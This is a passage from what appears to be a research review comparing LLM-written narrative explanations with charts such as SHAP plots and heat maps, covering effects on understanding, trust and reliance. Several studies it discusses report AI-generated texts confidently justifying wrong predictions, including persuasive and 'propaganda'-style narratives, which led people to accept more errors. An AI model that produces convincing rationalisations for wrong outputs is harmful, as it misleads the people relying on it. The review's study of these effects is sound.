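The experiment had no text-only group, and the chart-only version wasn't a strong baseline. It named the chart type and described the task, but gave no instructions for reading the chart. The researchers left these out on purpose because such charts are supposed to be understandable on their own. This fairly tests the charts as published, but two fixed sentences on how to read a beeswarm plot might have produced much of the same gain without a language model.

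Another problem is that the understanding question asked about "how the model works", but four of the charts explained only a single prediction. The other three described the model's behaviour as a whole. A plot of one patient's SHAP values contains little information about how the model treats other patients, so a text about it shouldn't help much with understanding the model. Yet perceived understanding rose by 0.36 for the single-prediction charts and 0.32 for the others. Some participants probably overestimated what they had learned from the single-prediction explanations.

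### How well the gains hold up

Truss and colleagues reran their analysis in several ways, and the understanding result survived all of them. The trust result is less secure.

| Analysis | Participants | Understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 128 | +0.35 | +0.26 |
| Only people who passed every attention check | 75 | +0.38 | +0.28 |
| Without two texts that included favourable performance information | 128 | +0.31 | +0.21 |
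| Only the first half of each session | 128 | +0.35 | +0.10 |
| Earlier round with GPT-4o | 63 | +0.43 | +0.30 |

Fifty-three people failed at least one attention check. Of these, 41 missed the same simple question, whether 2010 came after 1990, and 27 of those 41 passed the other two checks. The researchers suspect that the question or its answer key was faulty. The results for the remaining 75 people are almost the same, so inattention is unlikely to explain the gains.

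Favourable figures in the texts are a more serious worry. The circuit-board text reported that heat maps had made inspectors more accurate, another text contained good news about performance, and a third contained bad news. Leaving out the two favourable texts reduced the trust gain by about a fifth, so they can't account for most of it. But the researchers point out that the other texts had the same structure, fluency and framing. Their prompt had told GPT-5.6 Sol to include accuracy improvements where the original study reported any, and to end every text with how the explanation "helps real users". The prompt therefore encouraged a favourable picture of the AI in all seven texts, and dropping two of them doesn't remove that influence.

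In the first half of each session, before participants switched formats, perceived understanding was still 0.35 points higher with the text. Trust was only 0.10 points higher, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.32, so the format may have had no effect on trust. Truss and colleagues reply that this analysis leaves out half the data, and that the result is no longer significant because precision is lower, not because the estimate changed. Precision is much lower, but the estimate also fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and a difference of 0.26 would have been significant even with the larger margin of error. The interval still includes 0.26, so the full effect could be real. The researchers accept that their evidence on trust depends on people having seen both formats, and that a comparison between separate groups doesn't confirm it.

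*Mind the XAI Gap* also found that the text had a clear advantage only once people could compare it with the chart. A bank that added text to its charts for all new customers might therefore see little change in how much those customers said they trusted its predictions.

### How much of the text people read

Adding the text barely changed the time people spent on each page. The median rose from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people probably didn't read the whole circuit-board text, which is nearly 200 words long and would take most adults close to a minute. The median time on that page, including answering the questions, was 14.8 seconds, slightly less than the 16.0 seconds people spent on the heat map alone.

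Most participants can't have read the whole text, yet this page had the largest gain in perceived understanding. They may have skimmed it for the sentence about what the yellow area means, which could be all they needed. Or just having an explanation on the page may have made them feel better informed. Two results suggest that the ratings didn't depend much on careful reading. People whose perceived understanding rose most spent, if anything, slightly less extra time on the pages with text. And people who rated the explanations as more helpful gave higher ratings for understanding and trust overall, but the text didn't raise their ratings more than other people's.

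The earlier round, in October 2025, used the same seven charts with texts from GPT-4o. Its 63 participants reported gains of 0.43 and 0.30, so the main result is unlikely to be a fluke or specific to one language model. But they spent almost twice as long on the pages with text, a median of 41.1 seconds compared with 21.4 without it. Truss and colleagues have no explanation for this and warn against assuming that added text takes no extra time.

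### Whether understanding produced the trust

Truss and colleagues also asked why trust had risen. They used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through some other variable, here perceived understanding, and a part that doesn't. On average, the text raised a participant's rating of understanding by 0.351 points. Participants whose understanding rose by one point more than other people's also tended to raise their trust rating by 0.682 points more. Multiplying these two numbers gives the indirect effect, the part of the trust gain that goes along with understanding:

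$$0.351 \times 0.682 \approx 0.239$$

The indirect effect accounted for 0.239 of the total 0.255 gain in trust, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.115 to 0.380. The remaining 0.016 is indistinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o round gave a similar indirect effect of 0.254. People may have trusted the predictions more because they understood the models better, but these results don't establish that.

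The analysis can't establish that text raised trust by making people feel they understood the prediction, because each participant rated both understanding and trust on the same page. The result would be the same if participants simply liked the text and so gave both higher ratings, and much the same if they first decided to trust the prediction and then felt that they understood it. The researchers acknowledge that they measured perceived understanding but did not manipulate it separately, so the indirect effect doesn't by itself show causation. In a stronger experiment, researchers could teach some participants to read the charts beforehand, without saying anything favourable about the models, and check whether their trust also rose.

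Even if perceived understanding did raise trust, people may have understood less than they thought. The researchers consider it possible that the text helped people understand the chart, or that its logical tone gave them an illusion of understanding and made the prediction seem more credible. Their experiment had no comprehension questions that could distinguish between these possibilities. For high-stakes uses, they recommend testing comprehension, error detection and people's decisions as well as collecting ratings.

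The written comments don't settle the question either. Two-thirds of participants mentioned understanding or clarity and 43 per cent mentioned trust or confidence, but many would have used those words whatever they thought, because they were asked whether the explanations changed their understanding or trust. The researchers counted the words by computer without checking whether each comment was positive or negative.

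Better understanding can also lower trust, for example when an explanation reveals that a model relies on an accidental pattern in its data. In this experiment, average trust rose for all seven charts. The predictions may have deserved more trust than people gave them based on the charts alone, or a fluent text might have improved the ratings of almost any prediction. The experiment can't show which because it included no wrong predictions.

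## Whether narratives improve tested comprehension

Few researchers who compare written explanations with charts have asked questions with right and wrong answers. Martens and colleagues did so in the last of their four surveys on XAIstories, and people scored higher with the stories than with SHAP plots. In the first three surveys, the researchers mostly asked whether people found the stories convincing.

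### How convincing people found the stories

The best-known result comes from 66 members of the public, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who read stories about predictions such as whether a student would fail mathematics. Asked yes or no whether each story was a convincing interpretation of the prediction, they said yes in 93.2 per cent of cases. They saw no SHAP plots, so they might have found those convincing too. They had also been told whether each prediction was right, so they were judging how well a story accounted for an outcome they already knew.

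A separate group of 36 data scientists, from the researchers' own network, read the stories with the force plots and SHAP values beside them. They found the stories convincing in 77.8 per cent of cases and a valuable addition to the plot in 81.4 per cent. Both groups also rated the stories in general, and the data scientists did so twice, once for their own use and once for the public's:

| Share who agreed that the stories | Public | Data scientists, for themselves | Data scientists, for the public |
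|---|---|---|---|
| are easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| make people more confident that they understand | 79.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% |
| help people understand faster | 87.5% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| are something people would like to use | 92.2% | 61.1% | 83.3% |

Most of the data scientists didn't feel more confident themselves but expected that other people would. Five warned that the narratives contained assumptions that might be wrong, and six others saw little value in text that mostly repeated the chart.

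The team also wrote stories about counterfactuals, which are small changes to a case that would have changed the prediction. In one survey, 82 people looked at pictures that an AI had misclassified, such as a lighthouse labelled as a missile. They wrote their own explanation of the mistake and then compared it with one from GPT-4, which had been given information about which part of the picture affected the prediction. In the lighthouse picture, for example, blurring a cloud removed the "missile" label. People judged GPT-4's explanation at least as convincing as their own 75.4 per cent of the time.

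Martens and colleagues tested this figure against 50 per cent, but random answers would have produced about 67 per cent, because participants could choose their own explanation, GPT-4's or "similar", and the last two counted in GPT-4's favour. When GPT-4 had no counterfactual to work from, its explanations scored 66.8 per cent. In the journal version of the paper, Martens and colleagues also report that over 78 per cent of lay participants in an experiment with tabular data found counterfactual stories convincing.

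### Four questions about loans

In the fourth survey, 68 laypeople imagined working for a bank that used an AI to assess loan applicants. They answered four questions twice, once with a SHAP plot and once with a story. Only the first three questions had correct answers, which were based on how the model behaved.

| Question | Story | Plot | Difference in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% | 50.0 | below 0.001 |
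| How would a change in two features be likely to affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% | 16.2 | 0.029 |
| Which statement corresponds to the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% | 5.9 | 0.237 |
| Which credit decision would you make? (same as the model's) | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0 | 0.500 |

On the first question, 57 of the 68 people answered correctly with the story and 23 with the plot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The second result is weaker than it looks because the p-values come from a one-sided test, which only checks whether the stories did better. A two-sided test, which also checks whether the plots did better, roughly doubles its p-value to 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

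The fourth result should reassure anyone who worries that a good story persuades people to agree with the AI, because 30 people made the same decision as the model with each format. But each person made only one decision per format, so the survey could easily have missed a difference of 15 points in either direction. The wording may also have made people less likely to agree with the model, because it said that the bank accepted only clients with "above-average, high" creditworthiness. Someone could agree with the model that an applicant was a reasonable risk and still turn them down.

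In the survey, 72.1 per cent of respondents preferred stories for speed, but people took 10.6 per cent longer on average to answer with a story than with a chart. The difference wasn't significant, and answering took about a minute with either format.

Martens and colleagues argue that the extra time people spent on stories was useful. In their analysis, people who took longer over a story were more likely to answer correctly, and they found no significant relationship for plots. But the estimated gain per second was almost the same for both (a coefficient of 0.00059 for stories and 0.00061 for plots), though the estimate for plots was less precise. On either estimate, someone who took an extra minute would be only about 4 per cent more likely to be right, and people who take longer may simply be more careful.

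### Whether the questions favoured the stories

The researchers' prompt told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, and the first question asked for the best one-sentence summary. In the printed example, the rejected applicant has 20 features, and the story's last paragraph names the four that counted most against him: account status, employment, savings and recent credit. Story readers only had to find the answer that matched this paragraph, while people given the chart had to work out a summary from the feature contributions.

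The result is still useful, because a bank employee who has to explain a loan refusal to a customer needs this kind of summary, and many people apparently can't get one from a SHAP plot. But a plot with a one-line caption might have done just as well. A plot that showed only the most important features, as the stories did, might also have closed some of the gap.

The second question is harder to interpret, because SHAP values don't show what would happen if a feature changed. The researchers could get the right answer from the model, but participants couldn't find it in either format. A narrative that explains why a lender might worry about unemployment makes the answer easier to guess, and the guess will often be right because models often agree with common sense. Readers would guess wrong if the model had learned something odd, which is when they most need the explanation.

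The third question gives the fairest comparison, since both formats contained what people needed to answer it. Forty-six people were right with the story and 42 with the plot. Allowing for chance, the real difference could be from about 10 percentage points in favour of the plots to 22 in favour of the stories. However, each question concerned a different applicant, so the stories could have had an easier case unless the researchers swapped the applicants between formats.

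The survey is good evidence that people can summarise a decision better after reading a story that contains a summary, but much weaker evidence that they understand the model better.

### The same explanation as a graphic and as text

Software for explaining AI usually draws feature attributions as bars but puts other kinds of explanation into sentences, so comparing a chart with a text often means comparing two different explanations. To separate the effect of format from that of technique, researchers ran two online studies that presented each of three explanation techniques both as a graphic and as text. Participants saw one version of a LIME feature attribution, a rule listing conditions under which the model makes a given prediction, or a counterfactual.

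The AI predicted people's risk of obesity in one study and defendants' risk of reoffending in the other. Participants first made their own estimate, then saw the AI's prediction with its explanation and picked the features that had most influenced the prediction. The researchers scored what share of the chosen features were among the most important in the explanation, and what share of those most important features the participant had chosen.

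The explanation technique clearly affected these scores. People did best with rules, while those who saw counterfactuals understood the model about as well as a control group who saw only the prediction. The choice between graphics and text mattered more for trust. People found the graphics more trustworthy, although the ratings in favour of text would lead one to expect the opposite. This may be because the graphics came with a detailed explanatory paragraph that 20 people, including 11 laypeople, had checked beforehand. Few charts in other experiments were explained so thoroughly.

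The scoring probably favored the rules. A rule lists a few features that a reader can copy, whereas an attribution includes features with large and small effects, and the reader has to decide which ones count. A counterfactual lists the features that would have to change to alter the prediction, and these aren't necessarily the most important ones. Different questions might have changed the ranking of the techniques, but they wouldn't obviously have given text an advantage over graphics.

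### A story beside a causal graph

Deng and colleagues, who kept the facts and length of their two texts as similar as they could, also found at most a small benefit. On 2 September 2026, 240 adults took an online survey about two causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. One was about private tutoring and test scores, and the other about interest rates and inflation. All participants saw the graphs. Half also read a text that stated the relationships one by one, and the other half read a story with fictional characters that contained the same relationships and figures. Because everyone read a text, the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than a graph alone.

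Participants answered six multiple-choice questions. Two were about common causes, which can make unrelated things look connected. Two were about false patterns that appear when people look only at selected cases, such as years with high interest rates. The last two were about which variables to hold constant when measuring a total effect. Tutoring, for example, affects pupils' sleep and anxiety, and these affect their test scores. Someone who compares only pupils who sleep equally well will miss the part of tutoring's effect that works through sleep.

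On average, story readers answered 5.49 of the six questions correctly and readers of the direct text answered 5.28. More than three-quarters of all participants answered every question correctly, which left little room for the story to improve scores. In the main analysis, the odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with the story, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 7.10, so the result is compatible with either a large decrease or a large increase in the odds. A second analysis, which estimated the average effect across all participants instead of the effect for a given person, gave an odds ratio of 1.89 with an interval from 1.02 to 3.48. This result was just statistically significant, but the researchers had chosen the first analysis as their main test.

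The benefit was clearest for the questions about total effects. In the second analysis, accuracy on these was 9.1 percentage points higher with the story (interval 3.1 to 15.1). Over two questions, that is about 0.18 more correct answers, most of the total difference of 0.21. The main analysis also estimated a benefit, but again too imprecisely to confirm it, and Deng and colleagues want the result repeated with more questions.

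A story may suit this kind of question because it describes events in order. If a pupil in the story takes more tutoring, then sleeps badly, then does worse in the test, the reader can see that holding sleep constant would leave out part of tutoring's effect. SHAP values contain no such chain of events, so the benefit may not carry over to stories about them.

Readers of the story felt more present in the situation than readers of the direct text, averaging 5.77 against 5.22 on a seven-point scale. Their average trust in the model was slightly lower, at 5.57 against 5.73, though this difference could be due to chance.

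In a second study, 24 people could switch between an interactive graph, the direct text and the story. All used the graph or its values to orient themselves, and 20 used the direct text to check things such as whether an arrow stood for an increase or a decrease. Many turned to the story when they didn't know the subject. One participant understood why rice plants with a large leaf area are more likely to fall over only from the story, but also complained that it included unnecessary information. Seven participants found the characters or plot distracting.

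### What readers infer from missing information

Someone can correctly answer every question about what an explanation says and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. For each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements, so the correct answer for the other was always "cannot infer".

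One of the explanations was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. Participants could use it to check whether glucose was the most important, and 68 per cent got this kind of question right. Many also thought the chart showed whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk, which it did not.

The same happened with the other three explanations. People best understood a plot of how two measurements affected the prediction, getting 85 per cent right on what it showed. The scores were 53 per cent for a counterfactual in words and 50 per cent for the model itself, shown as a tree or an equation. With the counterfactual, only 39 per cent recognised when a statement couldn't be judged from the explanation, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three answers. The other explanations did worse. On average, participants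 chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of their eight statements, although it was the right answer for four.

People who did well on the first kind of statement did no better on the second. For the bar chart and the model itself, those who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who realised they couldn't. Participants found the bar chart and the plot easiest to understand, but these were also the explanations they most often read too much into.

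The second question in the loan survey asked how a change in two features would affect the decision. Xuan and colleagues used a very similar statement, about raising someone's body mass index and insulin, to identify people who read too much into a bar chart. Unlike that chart, SHAP plots show the direction of each contribution, but only for the applicant's actual values. Story readers who scored higher on the loan question may therefore have been more willing to go beyond the explanation, which a test with a "cannot infer" option would have revealed.

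Xuan and colleagues did not compare formats. The counterfactual was the only explanation in words, and participants found it hard to understand and lacking in detail, but it also contained different information from the charts. How a narrative would affect comprehension is still an open question. Its writer can state that the figures don't show what would happen if a feature changed. A language model prompted to give reasons is more likely to give readers further grounds for wrongly concluding that they do.

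### Understanding an unfair model

Truss and colleagues found that almost all of the gain in trust went along with a gain in perceived understanding. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested comprehension instead and found that people who understood the model better trusted it less.

The 818 participants, mostly non-experts, saw explanations of a model that recommended whether to approve loan applicants. The model took sex into account, and in a test set it approved 24 per cent of men and 1.4 per cent of women. For each applicant, participants said what the model would decide, which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision towards yes or no. They also rated the model's fairness and their trust in it.

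In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six kinds of explanation, including SHAP waterfall and force plots. People who scored higher on comprehension tended to trust the model less (correlation −0.28). A mediation analysis suggested that this was because they perceived more bias. Each additional point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Through perceived bias, then, each point of comprehension went with a loss of about 0.63 points of trust. Comprehension had no reliable effect on trust after controlling for perceived bias.

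People's ratings of how well they understood the model correlated only weakly with their comprehension scores. The correlation was 0.33, so the ratings account for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Anchors, the only explanation that was mostly text, had the lowest comprehension scores. This is little evidence about text as a format, because Anchors gives rules and the questions were about the contributions of individual features.

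Correlations like these can't show what causes what, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments, changing one thing at a time. The figures below are differences measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| What changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chart gave the size and direction of each feature's effect explicitly | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
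| A fairer model replaced the unfair one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| A different chart design made the bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first experiment, people understood an unfair model better, noticed more bias and trusted it less. In the second, the explanation stayed easy to understand but the model became fairer, and trust rose. Both changes in trust were appropriate. The third experiment is more worrying because trust rose even though the model was as unfair as before and people understood it about as well.

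These results don't refute those of Truss and colleagues, who measured how well people felt they understood and didn't include a model with an obvious fault. But they do show that understanding a model doesn't reliably lead people to trust it, because trust depends on what they find out. A company that wants its explanations to raise trust in every case therefore wants them to raise trust even in bad models, which good explanations shouldn't do.

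People may be slower to notice a fault that is less familiar than bias against women. Some participants thought even the fairer model discriminated, perhaps just because they saw sex among its inputs. Self-interest also affected trust more than any chart design did. People trusted the model far more when they thought it would give them a loan, or when they agreed that it shouldn't.

No participants in these experiments read a narrative, but a narrative could easily produce either the first result or the third. A sentence such as "being a woman lowered her chances" would make the bias easier to notice than a short bar would. But a fluent paragraph about the applicant's job and education that mentioned her sex only in passing might hide it.

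## What narratives do to reliance on right and wrong predictions

In the experiments in this section, the AI was sometimes wrong, but nobody had tampered with the explanations, so each one supported the AI's prediction even when it was wrong. In most of these experiments, people who read a narrative followed more of the right predictions and also more of the wrong ones. A useful explanation would lead people to follow more of the right predictions and fewer of the wrong ones.

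### Neutral, persuasive and absurd narratives

The 320 participants in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues judged either whether a person earned more than 108,000 dollars a year or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 72 to 76 per cent of the time for income and 67 to 69 per cent for students. One group saw nothing else. The other three also read a narrative, and the researchers varied the style they asked GPT-4o to write in:

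| Group (80 people each) | Style requested | Followed the AI, compared with prediction alone | Scored higher than the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | no text | | 24 (30.0%) |
| Neutral | an explanation | more often (p = 0.03) | 25 (31.2%) |
| Mildly persuasive | "a persuasive style" | perhaps more often (p < 0.09) | 18 (22.5%) |
| Extremely persuasive | "propaganda and logical fallacies" | no reliable difference | 19 (23.8%) |

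The three kinds of text were similar in length and reading difficulty, but the extreme ones were hard to take seriously. One describes a 28-year-old manager "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

Marusich and colleagues predicted before collecting data that more persuasive texts would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. But accuracy hardly differed between the groups, by about as much as chance alone would produce (F = 0.91, p = 0.44), and the type of explanation accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation. The type of explanation had a small effect on how often people followed the AI, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation, but the plainest text had the clearest effect. People's confidence was about as good a guide to their accuracy with narratives as without.

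Following an AI that is usually right should improve accuracy, so the researchers looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. With narratives, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. Much of the overall rise in reliance therefore seems to have come from wrong predictions. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance and report no significance test for it.

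Narratives could change how often people follow the AI even though accuracy scores stayed flat. Suppose the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and a narrative makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 3.5 points on the right predictions and lose 1.5 on the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises by 2 points, or one decision in 50, which an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect.

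Participants took much longer to decide after reading the extreme texts, and their times varied widely. Those times exclude the wait for the text to appear, so people may have been rereading it or trying to interpret it.

Slightly fewer people scored higher than the AI after reading a persuasive text, but this could be due to chance. Someone who follows every prediction can only equal the AI, so beating it requires overriding it when it is wrong. Across all four groups, 234 of the 320 participants scored no higher than the AI, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction.

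The experiment had no chart group, and GPT-4o both made the prediction and wrote the text justifying it, without SHAP values or any other measure of what had influenced the prediction. Its neutral text about the manager mentioned that she worked only 28 hours a week, but discounted this because executives often receive bonuses and stock options. A SHAP table might well have given her short hours a negative contribution, and a faithful narration would then have to present them as a reason to doubt the prediction. Such a text might increase reliance less.

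Because GPT-4o was no longer a recent model when the paper appeared, Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found similar patterns on automated measures of persuasive language. They don't expect texts from the newer models to change the results much, but they haven't tested those texts on people.

### A narrative added to a heat map

Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, compared a visual explanation alone with the same explanation plus a narrative. Participants identified dog breeds in photographs with help from an AI. Sometimes they saw only a Grad-CAM heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that contributed most to the prediction, and sometimes they also read a narrative written by GPT-4o.

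The narratives made people more confident, especially when the AI was right, but did not improve their overall accuracy. People also accepted more of the wrong predictions. They saw the heat map with or without the narrative, so the added text caused these effects. A heat map beside a narrative therefore doesn't necessarily protect readers from wrong predictions. For example, a coloured patch over a dog's head shows where the AI found its evidence but not whether that evidence points to the right breed.

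*Fool Me Once?* (2024) also compared text, heat maps and both together, using chest X-rays, but in this study the AI's explanations could be faulty as well as its predictions.

### Why trusting participants did worse

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which people who trusted the AI more made worse decisions. The 136 participants each read eight short passages, each with a question and an answer that supposedly came from an AI, and decided whether the answer was right. One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", but according to the passage the title was Khagan.

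Four of the eight answers were right and four wrong, though participants didn't know this. Some participants saw the passage with important words highlighted by software or by people. Others read an explanation written by a person or ChatGPT, or a sentence taken from the passage. Two groups had no explanation.

Overall, people accepted 515 of 544 right answers (95 per cent) and 261 of 544 wrong ones (48 per cent). No type of explanation reliably changed their scores. The text and highlighting groups answered different questions, so it makes sense to compare each with the group that had the same questions but no explanation:

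| Questions used for | Explanation | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 87 of 120 (73%) |
| Text | Written by a person | 92 of 120 (77%) |
| Text | ChatGPT | 81 of 120 (68%) |
| Text | Sentence from the passage | 81 of 120 (68%) |
| Highlighting | None | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Highlighting | Integrated gradients (software) | 97 of 120 (81%) |
| Highlighting | Conservative LRP (software) | 87 of 120 (73%) |
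| Highlighting | Chosen by people | 92 of 128 (72%) |
| Highlighting | The AI's answer only | 86 of 120 (72%) |

With only 15 or 16 people in a group, chance could have produced all these differences. ChatGPT's low score would not be surprising, because the researchers prompted it to explain why "the provided answer is correct" even when the answer was wrong. People trusted the AI less with ChatGPT's explanations than with sentences from the passage, so a fluent text doesn't always lead people to trust an AI more than a plain one does.

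Among people who saw an explanation, those who trusted the AI more tended to perform worse (correlation −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). Pafla and colleagues conclude that explanations pose a dilemma, because the better one seems, the more harm it can do when the answer is wrong.

These correlations are weaker evidence for the dilemma than they appear, though the dilemma is real. Nearly everyone accepted the AI's right answers, so people's scores depended almost entirely on how many of its four wrong answers they rejected. Someone who trusted the AI completely would get four out of eight. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, the same person would have scored 90 per cent, and the correlation might have reversed. The researchers note that their 50 per cent accuracy rate favoured distrust. Participants also rated their trust at the end, when those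 who had spotted several wrong answers had good reason to trust the AI less. Good performance may therefore have lowered trust, rather than low trust improving performance.

### Explanations that readers can check

Accepting more right predictions doesn't have to mean accepting more wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools:

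| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations increased agreement with right answers by 26.7 points and corrections of wrong ones by 20 points, compared with showing the prediction alone. A general increase in trust would also have raised agreement with right answers, but it would have reduced corrections, so the explanations must have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also received the best ratings for clarity, perceived understanding and trust, so in this case the highest-rated format was also the one that worked best. Even with these explanations, people failed to correct more than half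 of the wrong answers.

A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. If the explanation gets an argument wrong, a careful reader can notice by rereading the question. Pafla and colleagues cite a claim by Fok and Weld that explanations based on feature importance usually don't allow this kind of check, because they show which features influenced the model but not whether its recommendation is right. A narrative about SHAP values has the same limitation. The owner of our house could confirm from the table that age lowers the predicted price by 15,000 dollars and still not know whether the house is worth 250,000.

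People who are able to check may not do so. Participants in Pafla and colleagues' study also had all the information they needed, and ChatGPT's explanations did not measurably help them.

### Moles and melanomas

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared text explanations with visual ones and reported results separately for right and wrong predictions. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma (a cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 pictures with and without the AI's prediction, which was right for ten and wrong for two.

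Everyone saw the prediction in one of four ways. Some people saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. Others saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar pictures with the same label, or a text by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed when they had the AI's help:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
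| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Of the four displays, text improved people's accuracy most when the AI was right and reduced it most when the AI was wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, however, people lost significantly more accuracy with text than with only the AI's prediction and confidence (p = 0.035), although this result is based on only two pictures per person.

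The texts applied vague medical criteria to partly present features more often than they described features that weren't there, which was rare. In one case the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the text supported this with the claim that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A reader who looks for a mismatch in an irregular mole will probably find one. Xu and colleagues suggest that naming a feature changes how people see an ambiguous picture, and that a fluent account creates an illusion of understanding. They acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, so a more cautious text might have done less harm.

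Three dermatologists rated the quality of every explanation. When the AI was right, its prediction helped people more if it came with text than with the heat map or similar pictures, and the advantage was most noticeable for explanations the dermatologists had rated as poor. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, which reports on the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing.

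### When following the AI more is a gain

These results make text look bad at helping people tell right predictions from wrong ones, but it still came out ahead overall, because the AI was right five times out of six. When there are only two options, the effect of changing the format is:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = p \times \Delta_{\text{right}} - (1 - p) \times \Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here p is the share of predictions that are right. Δ_right is the increase in how often people follow right predictions, and Δ_wrong is the same for wrong ones. In the skin experiment, replacing the plain prediction with text added 4.8 points of accuracy when the AI was right and cost another 6.5 when it was wrong:

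$$0.833 \times 4.8 - 0.167 \times 6.5 \approx 2.9$$

If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, text would lose its advantage over the plain prediction when the AI's accuracy fell to about 58 per cent, and its advantage over the heat map at about 60 per cent. Below each level, text would be the worse option.

People who always follow the AI end up as accurate as it is, whether that is better or worse than they would do alone. Lay people judging the skin pictures without the AI were right 69.7 per cent of the time and the AI 83.3 per cent, so always following it would have gained them 13.6 points. With the AI's help they gained 6.1 points on average, or 7.7 with text. On this measure they relied on the AI too little, and text brought them closer to the best they could do without learning to spot its mistakes.

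The same reasoning applies to the 234 people in Marusich and colleagues' experiment who failed to beat the AI. But a person who is better than the AI usually does worse when persuaded to follow it more often. The 86 people who did beat it would have scored lower if a narrative had convinced them to accept every prediction.

Greater accuracy is also not always better, because the formula counts all mistakes equally, and missing a melanoma is usually much worse than worrying about a mole. Across all four displays, most of the improvement came from pictures of moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Half the pictures showed moles and the overall gain was 6.1 points, so accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about one point. An AI like this one would mainly spare people unnecessary worry and doctor visits.

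An average can also hide which cases people should leave to the AI. Xu and colleagues found that the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but performed poorly with unusual symptoms and unexpected features in the picture. Following it more therefore helps when the signs are subtle, but can hurt in the other cases. A narrative that is equally convincing in both kinds of case doesn't help people tell them apart.

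### Whether doctors follow narratives too

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. The doctors saw pictures of many skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 per cent of the time. The AI's prediction was right in about 79 per cent of cases, and seeing it increased the doctors' accuracy by 21.5 percentage points.

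Doctors benefited least from text, the format that had helped lay people most. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with text and by 25.8 points when they saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. This difference could be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the effect of adding text runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4.

Wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy with any display. The researchers conclude that doctors' expertise protects them from bad advice. That may be true, but this test was unlikely to show otherwise, because most of the doctors' diagnoses of these pictures were wrong before they saw the AI's. A doctor who is already wrong can adopt the AI's wrong diagnosis without losing any accuracy. Finding out whether doctors were misled would require counting how often they switched to the diagnosis the AI had suggested.

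A comparison with 320 medical students provides better evidence because they did the same task as the doctors. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. But the researchers classed people as "deferential" if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. This group would also include students who rejected the AI's wrong answers but couldn't identify the disease themselves, so part of the difference could come from a lack of knowledge rather than a greater willingness to follow the AI.

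The doctors' caution also meant that they often failed to put a right diagnosis first. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, far below the AI's 79 per cent. One of their three diagnoses was right about 60 per cent of the time, so many seem to have listed the AI's suggestion second or third. That could be sensible for a doctor who has only a picture and can't examine the patient. If text made the doctors more sceptical, it may have made them reject good advice as well as bad.

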